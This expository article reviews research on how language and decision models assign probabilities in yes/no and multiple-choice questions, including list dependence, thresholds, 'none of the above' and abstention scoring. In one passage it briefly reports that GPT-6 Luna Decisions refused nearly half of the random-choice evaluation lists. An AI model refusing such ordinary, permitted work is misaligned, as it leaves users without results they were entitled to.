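Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI unveiled in September 2026, answers both yes/no and choice questions. For a yes/no question, it returns a number for how confident it is that a statement is true, while for a choice question it returns a distribution over the supplied options (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). According to *Beyond Calibration*, its developer describes choice questions as relative to their options and yes/no questions as absolute.

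Rescaling a real model's yes/no probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't reproduce its choice probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* asked about 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. Jev's separate yes/no probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, read from its first token, to 0.71. Jev's yes/no and choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average before rescaling and 0.096 after. For Qwen3.8-27B, rescaling reduced the difference only from 0.131 to 0.085. The award example shows what rescaling can hide, but a model's yes/no probabilities can't be recovered from its choice probabilities, or the reverse.

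### Wrong options that models also call true

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested whether models that reliably choose the right option also reject the wrong ones. They took knowledge questions from MMLU and MedMCQA and kept, for each model, only those that it answered correctly in every order of the options. They then turned each option into a separate true/false question. In another test, they replaced the right option with "none of the above", which thereby became the right answer. These are the results on MMLU, in per cent:

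| Model | Right option called true | Wrong options called false | Chose "none of the above" | Same, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 70.3 | 52.5 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA 3, 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA 3, 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 | 31.3 |
| Mixtral, 8x7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 | 40.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 | 48.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 | 50.6 |
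| ChatGPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 | 68.6 |

LLaMA 3 70B rejected only 41.7% of the wrong options. On a question with three wrong options, it would call about 1.75 of them true on average, in addition to the right one. Yet it had picked the right option in every order, so choosing the same option when the order changes doesn't show that a model considers the others false. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest did best, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

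A third test replaced the right option with meaningless tokens and told the models that they could reply "no answer". ChatGPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of questions and ChatGPT-4o mini on about 33%. Even LLaMA 3 70B struggled to follow the instruction, which suggests that models failed this test partly because they had difficulty giving the unusual reply.

From these results, Wang, Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that models choose the least incorrect option without regarding it as uniquely correct. Another possible explanation for the true/false results is that the models tend to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would accept every option, right or wrong. LLaMA 3 70B partly fits that pattern, but it accepted 97.2% of right options and 58.3% of wrong ones, so it did distinguish between them. If right options mostly get a higher probability of "yes" than wrong ones, a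 stricter cut-off could fix many of the errors, but we can't tell how many from counts of yes and no answers.

Two further tests used questions the models had got wrong. In one, the models could select several options, and when they did, their selections included the right one 79% to 94% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the models had recognised the right option but ranked it too low. However, a model that selected three of four options at random would include the right one 75% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how many options the models selected. In the other test, meaningless tokens replaced the wrong option a model had chosen, and the models then switched to the right answer on 31% to 58% of questions. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%, so only the higher figures are good evidence that the right answer had been a close second.

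Their measure of confidence is even weaker evidence. It compares the average probability of "yes" for right options with the average for the most strongly endorsed wrong option on each question, and the second average is 84% to 99% of the first. But the averages include only cases in which the model preferred "yes". A model that firmly rejected 99 out of 100 wrong options and confidently accepted the other would still appear almost equally confident in right and wrong options.

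The measure also uses the probability of "yes" among all tokens in the vocabulary, without rescaling it against "no". For LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU, the average probability of "yes" was 0.164 for right options and 0.163 for wrong ones. Since "no" was less probable than "yes", their combined probability averaged less than a third. A "yes" probability of 0.16 would rescale to a confidence of 0.94 if "no" had a probability of 0.01, but to 0.52 if "no" had a probability of 0.15. Nearly equal averages can therefore hide a large difference in the model's judgement.

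### Luce's formula and the clone test

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for how the probability of a choice depends on the list. Each option i has a fixed positive strength $v_i$, and its probability in a list S is its share of the total strength:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

Dividing the probability of option A by that of option B cancels the total, so their ratio is $v_A / v_B$ in every list that contains both. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third option can lower both probabilities, but only by the same proportion.

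Conditional probabilities for mutually exclusive options follow the same rule, with each option's absolute probability as its strength. In the award example, A stays three times as probable as B whether or not C is on the list. If adding an irrelevant option changes the ratio between two other options' probabilities in a model's outputs, those outputs aren't conditional probabilities from one fixed set of beliefs about the options.

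Luce's rule is unsuitable for options that are effectively the same. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and a blue bus then starts to run on the same route. The rule gives each option a probability of one third, so the car's probability falls even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. It is more sensible for the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the other. The psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects allows this. In his theory, a chooser picks a feature, drops the options that lack it and repeats until one option remains. Since the buses share every relevant feature, the blue bus takes probability mainly from the red one.

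Adding a near-copy of an option therefore separates the two theories. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran this clone test on Jev. They first offered it the right label for a text and the strongest wrong label, and then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The table shows average probabilities over 547 items, with the two theories' predictions worked out from the averages for the original pair:

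| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's formula | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got about a third of the probability shared by the two wrong labels, rather than the half that strict substitution predicts, so Jev treated it as a partial substitute. Adding the paraphrase lowered the original wrong label's probability from 0.344 to 0.236, although the evidence for that label was the same.

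### How much one added option changes Jev's odds

The clone test was part of a larger study for which Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, using customer requests with 77 or 150 possible labels and news stories with four. For each text they measured the odds of the right label against the strongest wrong one, first with only these two on the list and then with a third added.

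They report changes in odds in nats, which are units of the natural logarithm. A shift of x nats multiplies the odds by $e^x$, so one nat multiplies them by about 2.72. If two options hold all the probability and one of them has 0.70, its odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33 to 1. An upward shift of one nat makes them 6.34 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. The table converts the sizes that matter here:

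| Shift | Odds multiplied or divided by | A probability of 0.70 becomes | A probability of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 nats | 1.22 | 0.66 or 0.74 | 0.88 or 0.92 |
| 0.52 nats | 1.68 | 0.58 or 0.80 | 0.84 or 0.94 |
| 1 nat | 2.72 | 0.46 or 0.86 | 0.77 or 0.96 |

On the customer requests, adding one option shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats (root mean square, a measure of the typical shift in either direction). Identical calls to Jev can return different answers, so Rajput and colleagues ran each list twice and subtracted the variation between repeats. They also used every order of the three options. Paraphrases of the wrong label caused the largest shifts. Even a news topic added to a list of banking requests shifted the odds by at least 0.20 nats, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability.

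The figures describe contested items, the roughly one in four on which both labels had a probability of at least 0.05. The effect on the final answer was small. Across all the banking requests, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed the top choice on 5% to 6% of items, compared with 1% when the same list was sent again, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original 85.5%.

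The shifts grew as the list got longer. Rajput and colleagues extended it either with unrelated labels or with other labels from the same task:

| Options on the list | Shift, unrelated labels | Accuracy | Shift, same-task labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 nats | 85.2% | 0.26 nats | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 84.0% | 0.60 | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 81.4% | 0.80 | 83.9% |

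Listing 64 options from the same task instead of a handful did not affect accuracy, but it changed the odds for a typical contested item by a factor of 1.8.

Rescaling can't explain the shifts, because it reduces both labels' probabilities by the same factor and so leaves the odds between them unchanged. Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with Kev-4B, a model that scores each option independently and then rescales. Adding one option moved Kev-4B's odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. They infer that Jev's score for each option depends on the other options, though they didn't test the mechanism directly.

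They also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The ratios between the yes probabilities changed by no more than 0.02 nats, whatever other options were listed. But picking the option with the highest yes probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for the yes/no questions and 84.9% for the choice. Comparing the options seems to help the model decide between labels that both fit a text fairly well, but it also makes the probabilities depend on the list.

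All these results are for Jev 1.13.0 and short label names. TypeSafe AI has since introduced version 1.14.0 in a release post, *Jev*, and this version may behave differently.

### Rankings survive better than probabilities

Laya, the small open decision model, also shows this dependence. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) gave it lists of 2 to 35 options, in which each longer list contained the shorter ones. The log-odds of the right option against a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the list doubled in length. In Jev, by contrast, long lists of unrelated labels hurt the right answer. Because the direction differs between models, a general correction for list length is unlikely to work.

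Khan, Tiwari and R also had Laya compare the right option with each of the other options in turn, and combined the results to predict its behaviour on the full list. The predictions were within 4.7 percentage points for accuracy but off by 9 to 23 points for the probabilities.

In *JevCascade*, Li and Chen (2026) found that rankings were similarly stable in six families of decision models. They took the probabilities from a full list, crossed out the options missing from a shorter one, and checked whether the highest remaining option was right. For most shorter lists, this predicted the model's actual accuracy to within 2 percentage points. The error reached up to 14.2 points when the short list contained only the labels the model had favoured. Users most need reliable probabilities when options are close rivals like these. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, because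 some become right and others become wrong.

Models that generate text may depend on the list even more, because the options are part of the text they read. When Li and Chen tested two Qwen3 models, the same method erred by 1.6 to 15.8 points on lists of 15 options, compared with about 0.5 for the decision models. Rajput and colleagues found that adding one option caused shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats in a Qwen3.5 base model. But that model was right on only 54.9% of the contested pairs, so its preferences may already have been weak.

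*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. When the options include "not at all important", a language model might put 84% on "very important" and 7% on "not very important". Removing that option, which had attracted very little probability, might change the figures to 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" against "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of almost 0.9 nats.

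### Several correct options, and what a threshold means

A list may also contain more than one right answer. The options' probabilities must still add up to 1, so they can't all match the options' chances of being right. If two options are both certain to be right, for example, at most one can have a probability of 1. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* examined how three decision models divide the total. The tasks were to choose the tools needed for a request (MetaTool), the passages that support an answer (HotpotQA) and the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a case violates (ECtHR). The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities among the correct choices, in percentage points. The last three columns show the same gap for lists of five identical copies of one correct choice.

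| Model | MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR | Copies: MetaTool | Copies: HotpotQA | Copies: ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 74 | 60 | 58 | 18 | 26 | 17 |
| Liquid d1 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 55 | 57 | 61 | 79 | 75 | 51 |

One question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the options include one passage with each player's date of birth. Both passages are necessary, but Jev gave a probability of 0.93 to Rubin's and 0.07 to Sharapova's. Unequal probabilities aren't always a mistake, since one correct option may be more relevant than another. But relevance can't explain why identical copies of an option also got very unequal probabilities. Their positions in the list were part of the cause.

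When a list contains several correct options, a low probability for one of them doesn't mean that the model rejects it. When the study removed the most probable correct option, Jev's average probability for the next most probable correct one rose from 0.11 to 0.71 on MetaTool and from 0.17 to 0.66 on HotpotQA.

Developers recommend probability thresholds for deciding which options to accept, and an example in TypeSafe's documentation uses 0.25 to select several choices. A threshold t can accept at most 1/t options from one list, so a threshold above 0.5 can never accept two, however certain the model is of both. The models ranked every correct choice above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the lists, but the best single threshold for each model and dataset selected exactly the right set in 34% to 64% of lists. These thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, far lower than a user would take as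 a sign of confidence.

A threshold can still be useful on a fixed list with exactly one right answer. The same study found an ECE of 0.01 to 0.14 on such lists, so a high probability often went with a high chance of being right. However, the threshold applies only to that list. For example, a company might automatically forward requests whose top label has a probability of at least 0.90. Adding a label, even one that has nothing to do with the request, can cause a shift of 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.88 and sends the request to a human instead. Rajput and colleagues advise users to set thresholds again whenever the options change, and to remove near-duplicates.

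They also suggest using the choice question to pick an answer and yes/no questions to get scores that are comparable across lists. The yes/no scores need their own threshold. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, the yes/no probabilities had an ECE of 0.08 to 0.18 after the study excluded those below 0.1, most of which belonged to obvious distractors. Selecting by yes/no probability recovered the exact set of correct choices less often than selecting by list probability in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations.

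## What a "none of the above" option does

Rescaling the probabilities of the listed options hides the chance that the right answer isn't on the list. A "none of the above" option gives that chance a place of its own. The option names no person, city or number that a model could compare with the rest, so its probability has to come from the model's judgement of all the others:

$$P(\text{none of the above}) = 1 - \sum_{i \in \text{listed}} P(i \text{ is right})$$

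The formula applies when at most one listed option can be right. Suppose a model thinks that the capital of Australia is Canberra with probability 0.40, Sydney with 0.35, Melbourne with 0.15, Perth with 0.05, and somewhere else with 0.05. These are the probabilities it should give to three different lists:

| Option | All four cities listed | Option replaces Perth | Option replaces Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
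| Canberra | 0.42 | 0.40 | – |
| Sydney | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Perth | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| None of the above | – | 0.10 | 0.45 |

In the last column, the option's probability includes Canberra's 0.40 and the 0.05 for unlisted places. A model that compared only the cities would give Sydney 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64. The odds of Sydney against "none of the above" are 3.5 to 1 in one list and 0.78 to 1 in the other, so the option can't have the fixed strength that Luce's formula requires.

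If a model with consistent beliefs ranks the right answer first in the original list, it should choose "none of the above" when that option replaces the right answer. The option takes on at least the right answer's probability, which was already higher than any other option's. When "none of the above" replaces a distractor, the model may wrongly choose it. For example, a model that had put half of its belief on unlisted places would choose "none of the above" even with Canberra, the right answer, on the list. Accuracy should therefore hold steady or rise when "none of the above" is correct, and may fall when it is a distractor. Experiments have found large drops when it is correct and small drops when it is a distractor.

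### The first test on MMLU

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether their base models could judge each answer independently by replacing option D with "none of the above" throughout MMLU. The new option was correct on roughly a quarter of the questions.

Accuracy fell substantially, and calibration on option D, "none of the above", became much worse. Even the largest model chose D too rarely. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, a model that gives D too little probability must give the other three options too much in total. For example, if a model gives D an average probability of 0.10 when D is correct 25% of the time, the other three options share 0.90 but are correct only 75% of the time.

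Kadavath and colleagues found it particularly surprising that the problem remained with five worked examples in the prompt. Twenty examples did not improve performance either. If the examples had the same format as the questions, "none of the above" would have been the right answer in about five of the twenty, so the models would have had evidence of how often to choose it.

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found a similar weakness in later models. They replaced a randomly chosen option with "none of the above" in questions from six benchmarks and tested 18 open models with five worked examples in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Instruction-tuned models had no clear advantage over base models, and the comparison varied by model family.

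### As the right answer and as a distractor

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested the option's two roles separately on MMLU. In one version it replaced the right answer on every question, and in the other it replaced a random distractor. The 28 models reasoned step by step before giving a letter. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Original question | Option is the right answer | Option is a distractor |
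|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9 | 60.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 93.1 | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0 | 38.4 | 82.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

Models lost an average of 39 points of accuracy when "none of the above" was the right answer and 6 points when it was a distractor. Their ranking hardly changed when it was a distractor. When it was the right answer, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest accuracy but still lost 25 points, and Claude 3 Haiku did worse than guessing.

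The smaller loss implies that the models sometimes chose "none of the above" when a right answer was on the list. If they had ignored the option, they would have had one fewer wrong answer to choose from, and their accuracy should have risen.

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for an immediate answer and measured the probability of the letter it chose. When "none of the above" was the right answer, this probability fell by only 0.03 on average, with changes across subjects ranging from −0.06 in international law to +0.01 in college mathematics. The model's accuracy when it reasoned first had fallen by 40 percentage points. If its accuracy without reasoning fell by a similar amount, its overconfidence grew by more than 35 points.

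The wording of the option also mattered. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, when the option was right:

| Wording | Llama, 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4 | 22.4 | 37.6 |
| No valid options | 21.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6 | 35.8 | 49.4 |
| None of the above | 32.3 | 31.7 | 47.6 |

Better wording could gain 10 to 20 points over the worst, but no wording brought any of the three models above 50%.

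### What fine-tuning changed

Tam and colleagues also tried to train the weakness away in Llama 3 8B. They had the model answer MMLU training questions in all three versions, and kept the questions on which it produced both right and wrong answers. One model learned from the right answers alone. Another learned from pairs of a right and a wrong answer, a method known as direct preference optimisation. The comparison model had training only on questions without the option. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tested whether the effects carried over. Accuracies are in per cent:

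| Questions | Comparison model | Trained on right answers | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, option is right | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, option is a distractor | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, option is right | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, option is a distractor | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

Training on pairs doubled accuracy on MMLU questions where "none of the above" was right, but lowered it by 9 points where that option was wrong. In a test like that of Kadavath and colleagues, where the option is right a quarter of the time, the two effects would nearly cancel on MMLU, with a weighted accuracy of 55.2% for the comparison model and 55.5% for the one trained on pairs. On GPQA, weighted accuracy would fall from 33.8% to 32.2%. The training mainly made the model more likely to choose "none of the above", with little sign that it became better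 at recognizing when that was the right answer.

The same problem affects any test in which "none of the above" is always right, because a model that always chose it would score 100%. Such a test needs a companion version in which that option is a distractor.

### Why mathematics suffers less

Tam and colleagues report much smaller losses in accuracy in mathematics than in subjects that call for judgement, but their figures differ between the abstract and the main text. The abstract gives drops of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. The main text gives 18% for college mathematics, 20% for high-school mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative percentages, and the appendix has no table by subject. The two sets agree if the abstract uses points and the main text uses relative percentages.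 A fall of 48.1 points from an accuracy of 72.5% is a relative fall of 66.3%, and a fall of 14.6 points from an accuracy between 73% and 81% is a relative fall of 18% to 20%.

Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematical problem first and then look for it among the options. If the answer isn't there, the model can choose "none of the above" without judging how good the other options are. A question in business ethics may have no answer the model could work out before reading the options. GPT-4o mini's confidence fits this account. In college mathematics, the probability of its chosen letter rose by 0.048 on questions it answered correctly with "none of the above" included, and did not change on the others.

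Even on questions that can be answered by calculation, a model may often fail to choose "none of the above" when it is correct. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics problems with five options. When the last option was right on every problem, accuracy was 32.3% with the wording "None of the above" and 16.7% with "Something else". When it was right on a fifth of the problems, overall accuracy was 74.3% and 69.7%, respectively. Calculating first helps only if the model gets the right result and then chooses the last option when that result isn't listed.

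### Lists with no correct choice

Three decision models used the option almost perfectly when the alternatives were obviously wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* gave them lists that contained no correct choice apart from "none of the above". Some lists held random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, and others held the distractors that originally came with the question. The table gives the share of lists on which each model chose the option:

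| Contents of the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, random choices | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Passages, random choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages, original distractors | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Legal articles, original distractors | 37% | 7% | 17% |

GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused nearly half of all the lists of random choices in the study, so its figures cover an incomplete set.

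The legal lists came from cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found no violation of any listed article. The facts of such a case may relate to several articles without amounting to a violation of any. So the models had to decide whether the best candidate was good enough, and they usually accepted it.

The two kinds of passage list give the clearest comparison, because the task and the wording of the option stay the same. More plausible distractors lowered the share from 100% to between 79% and 88%. The legal lists also differ in subject and difficulty, so distractor plausibility may not explain their whole shortfall.

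### Four explanations

Models may avoid the option's label, which would explain accuracies below chance, such as Claude 3 Haiku's. The option's position alone can't explain them, at least for models that answer questions about videos. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried the option at every position in the list, and the models still chose it too rarely. But the decision models readily chose the same label when nothing else fitted, so avoiding the label can't be the main cause of their failures on legal cases.

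Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, trace the problem to training data. The phrase is common in exams but seldom the right answer, so a model that relies on learned associations would avoid it. Even a model that reasons well could make this mistake if it has the wrong expectation. Suppose the 0.45 in the Australian example suits a test in which the option is right on a quarter of the questions. If the model expects it to be right on only 5%, the odds shrink by a factor of

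$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.25/0.75} = 0.158$$

The option's probability falls from 0.45 to 0.11, and Sydney's rises from 0.35 to 0.56. The model would then be fairly confident in a wrong answer, although its beliefs about the cities had not changed.

Two findings count against rarity as a full explanation. Kadavath and colleagues gave their models twenty worked examples, which should have corrected the expectation but did not help. If models had learned to avoid the familiar phrase, they should have done better with a less familiar one such as "Answer not found", but all three models Tam and colleagues tested did worse with it.

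Sánchez Salido and colleagues also suspect that models recall memorised answers instead of reasoning. On average, accuracy fell by 57% of its original value on the public MMLU questions and by 50% on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, which models are less likely to have seen. The larger fall on public questions is consistent with memorisation, but the tests also differ in subject matter and number of options, so memorisation may not be the cause.

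Some of the measured failures are caused by faults in the questions. Kadavath and colleagues thought that replacing an option with "none of the above" made sense for the vast majority of MMLU, but later studies found more exceptions. One question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Replacing "a fetus" with "none of the above" leaves "an embryo", which describes the stage just before and is arguably a better answer than "none of the above". *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns against using the option when answers are a matter of judgement rather than absolutely true or false. Elhady and colleagues estimate that about 20% of MMLU questions ask for the best of several defensible answers, and left these unchanged.

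Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select suitable questions, but it agreed with human judgements on only 72.4% of a sample, so some faulty questions probably remained. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a clinician checked 100 altered questions from a medical exam. Only 68 passed, but all six models still lost between 9 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on those. Faulty questions therefore account for only part of the drop.

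The remaining explanation is that models rank options better than they judge whether the best one is true. This is close to the hypothesis of Wang, Zhao and colleagues that models choose the least incorrect option, and it fits the decision models' trouble with plausible distractors. In the video study, when the right answer was missing, models chose "none of the above" more often on questions they had originally answered correctly, so the choice depends partly on knowledge. Even on those questions, they usually picked a distractor. Most models chose "none of the above" less often on questions about the order of events, where the distractors were closer in meaning to the missing answer. Showing models more frames of a video raised their accuracy on the original questions but made them less likely to choose "none of the above" when the right answer was missing.

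This explanation has the best support, although expectations and wording clearly contribute. Familiar names may also draw probability away from "none of the above". When Abdallah and colleagues corrected for popularity, accuracy on lists containing that option rose by 2 to 4 points in seven models.

### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason lose less accuracy. The first three models in this table took the MMLU test of Sánchez Salido and colleagues, and the last three took the medical test of Bedi and colleagues. Accuracies are in per cent:

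| Model | Test | Original | Option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | MMLU | 72 | 60 |
| o3-mini | MMLU | 89 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU | 86 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medical | 93 | 84 |
| o3-mini | Medical | 96 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Medical | 81 | 43 |

The prompt in the medical test asked every model to reason step by step, so the advantage of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, can't come only from writing out their reasoning. Their training may have taught them to check options more carefully. However, the test had 68 questions and DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six more wrong answers, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

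Asking for reasoning has mixed effects on other models. On three versions of MMLU, Elhady and colleagues found an average loss of 5.6 points without reasoning and 5.2 points with it. Wang, Lin and colleagues gave a more specific instruction, to check each option against the video. Qwen3-VL then detected 48.2% of missing answers, up from 17.4%, and InternVL3.5 detected 25.7%, up from 13.6%. But Qwen3-VL's replies grew from about 8 tokens to over 1,000, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

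Newer models still make this error, though less often. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option and let models abstain. It found that Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose an invalid option on 9.1% of the questions it had reliably solved, and GPT-5-mini did so on 12.8%.

A model can also choose "none of the above" correctly by accident rather than through good judgement, for example when it calculates a wrong number and doesn't find it on the list. *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, compared models' answers with their explanations and found that several chose the option correctly without giving reasons that supported it. One small reasoning model, Fin-R1-7B, did well by checking whether the question gave enough information to justify any of the listed answers.

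### Comparison with human test-takers

People also find these questions hard. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That drop of about 20 points is roughly half the average drop for the 28 models, though the questions were different. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a theoretical analysis of exams, predicts that the option makes questions harder whether it is right or wrong, but that guessing reduces the effect when it is right.

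Exam researchers also have conflicting findings on whether the option helps separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The theoretical analysis attributes the conflict to how many questions in each exam include the option. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, a study of 128 students, found that the option made the test harder but did not significantly change this separation. Tam and colleagues found that the option increased the separation between language models in all four subject groups, with the largest increase when "none of the above" was the right answer.

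*Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) measured people's confidence on each question in four experiments. Replacing one of the wrong options with "none of the above" did not significantly change accuracy or confidence. Afterwards, though, participants estimated that they had been less confident on the questions that included "none of the above".

Two of the experiments, in a psychology course, each included one question on which "none of the above" was right and the distractors were especially tempting. Only 22% of the students in one class and 7% in the other chose it, yet the students were about as confident as on the other questions that included the option. One question per class is weak evidence, but the result matches the pattern in GPT-4o mini, whose confidence barely fell when the right answer was removed. Little also describes earlier research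 in which people answered more questions correctly from memory, with no options shown, than when "none of the above" was the right choice. They avoided the option even on questions they could have answered without a list.

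## What an "I don't know" or abstain option does

"None of the above" means that the correct answer isn't listed, while "I don't know" means that the model can't tell what the correct answer is. If a model is sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but the only cities listed are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, it should choose "none of the above". If Canberra is listed and the model can't decide between it and Sydney, "I don't know" is honest and "none of the above" is wrong. Prompts that let a model "abstain" often cover both cases.

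"None of the above" is right or wrong like any other option. Whether a model should say "I don't know" depends on both its confidence and the consequences of a mistake. A model that is 60% sure should answer a pub quiz question, but perhaps not one about a drug dose.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

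$$p\,r - (1 - p)\,c$$

This is positive when p(r + c) is greater than c, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{r + c}$$

If a right answer earns 4 points, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering is better on average than abstaining when the probability p of being right is above a threshold of 1/5, or 0.20. At p = 0.30, answering gains 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points on average, and at p = 0.10 it loses 0.5. Many exams have no penalty, which makes the threshold 0, so guessing never lowers the score. If abstaining earns a points, the threshold rises to (c + a)/(r + c), where r is the number of points for a right answer and c is the penalty for a wrong one.

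The rule needs the probability that the answer is right in absolute terms, which rescaled letter probabilities don't give.

### Removing the right option

Kim and Jung used the +4/−1/0 scoring in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They took 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and excluded 119 because the answer key was wrong or a second option could also be right. For example, a question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots listed both 1:04 and 15:60. They deleted the right option from each of the remaining 1,118 questions and let the models choose one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN".

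A model may pick a wrong option because it can't solve the problem. To limit such cases, Kim and Jung ran each model on the original questions three times and kept only those it answered correctly every time. The main prompt asked for reasoning and included "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." GPT-5 still picked an invalid option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

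Kim and Jung also varied the instruction and the penalty for six other models. The table gives the percentage of reliably solved questions on which each model picked an invalid option. The penalty is 1 in the first three columns.

| Model | Told only the scoring | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is correct | Same, penalty 0.5 | Same, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 13.2 |
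| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 12.1 |

Telling the models that there might be no correct option cut their failures by between a third and 71%. Telling them to abstain if unsure helped much less, and three models did slightly or clearly worse with it. One would expect this if the models had worked out the answer and were sure of it, but it wasn't among the options.

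Quadrupling the penalty changed no model's failure rate by more than 1.5 points. The models may have ignored the penalty, but this test can't establish that. The three penalties set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33, so they should change a model's decision only when its confidence in its best remaining option is between 0.11 and 0.33. A model that has calculated an answer and not found it among the listed options should give each option a probability near 0 and abstain at all three penalties.

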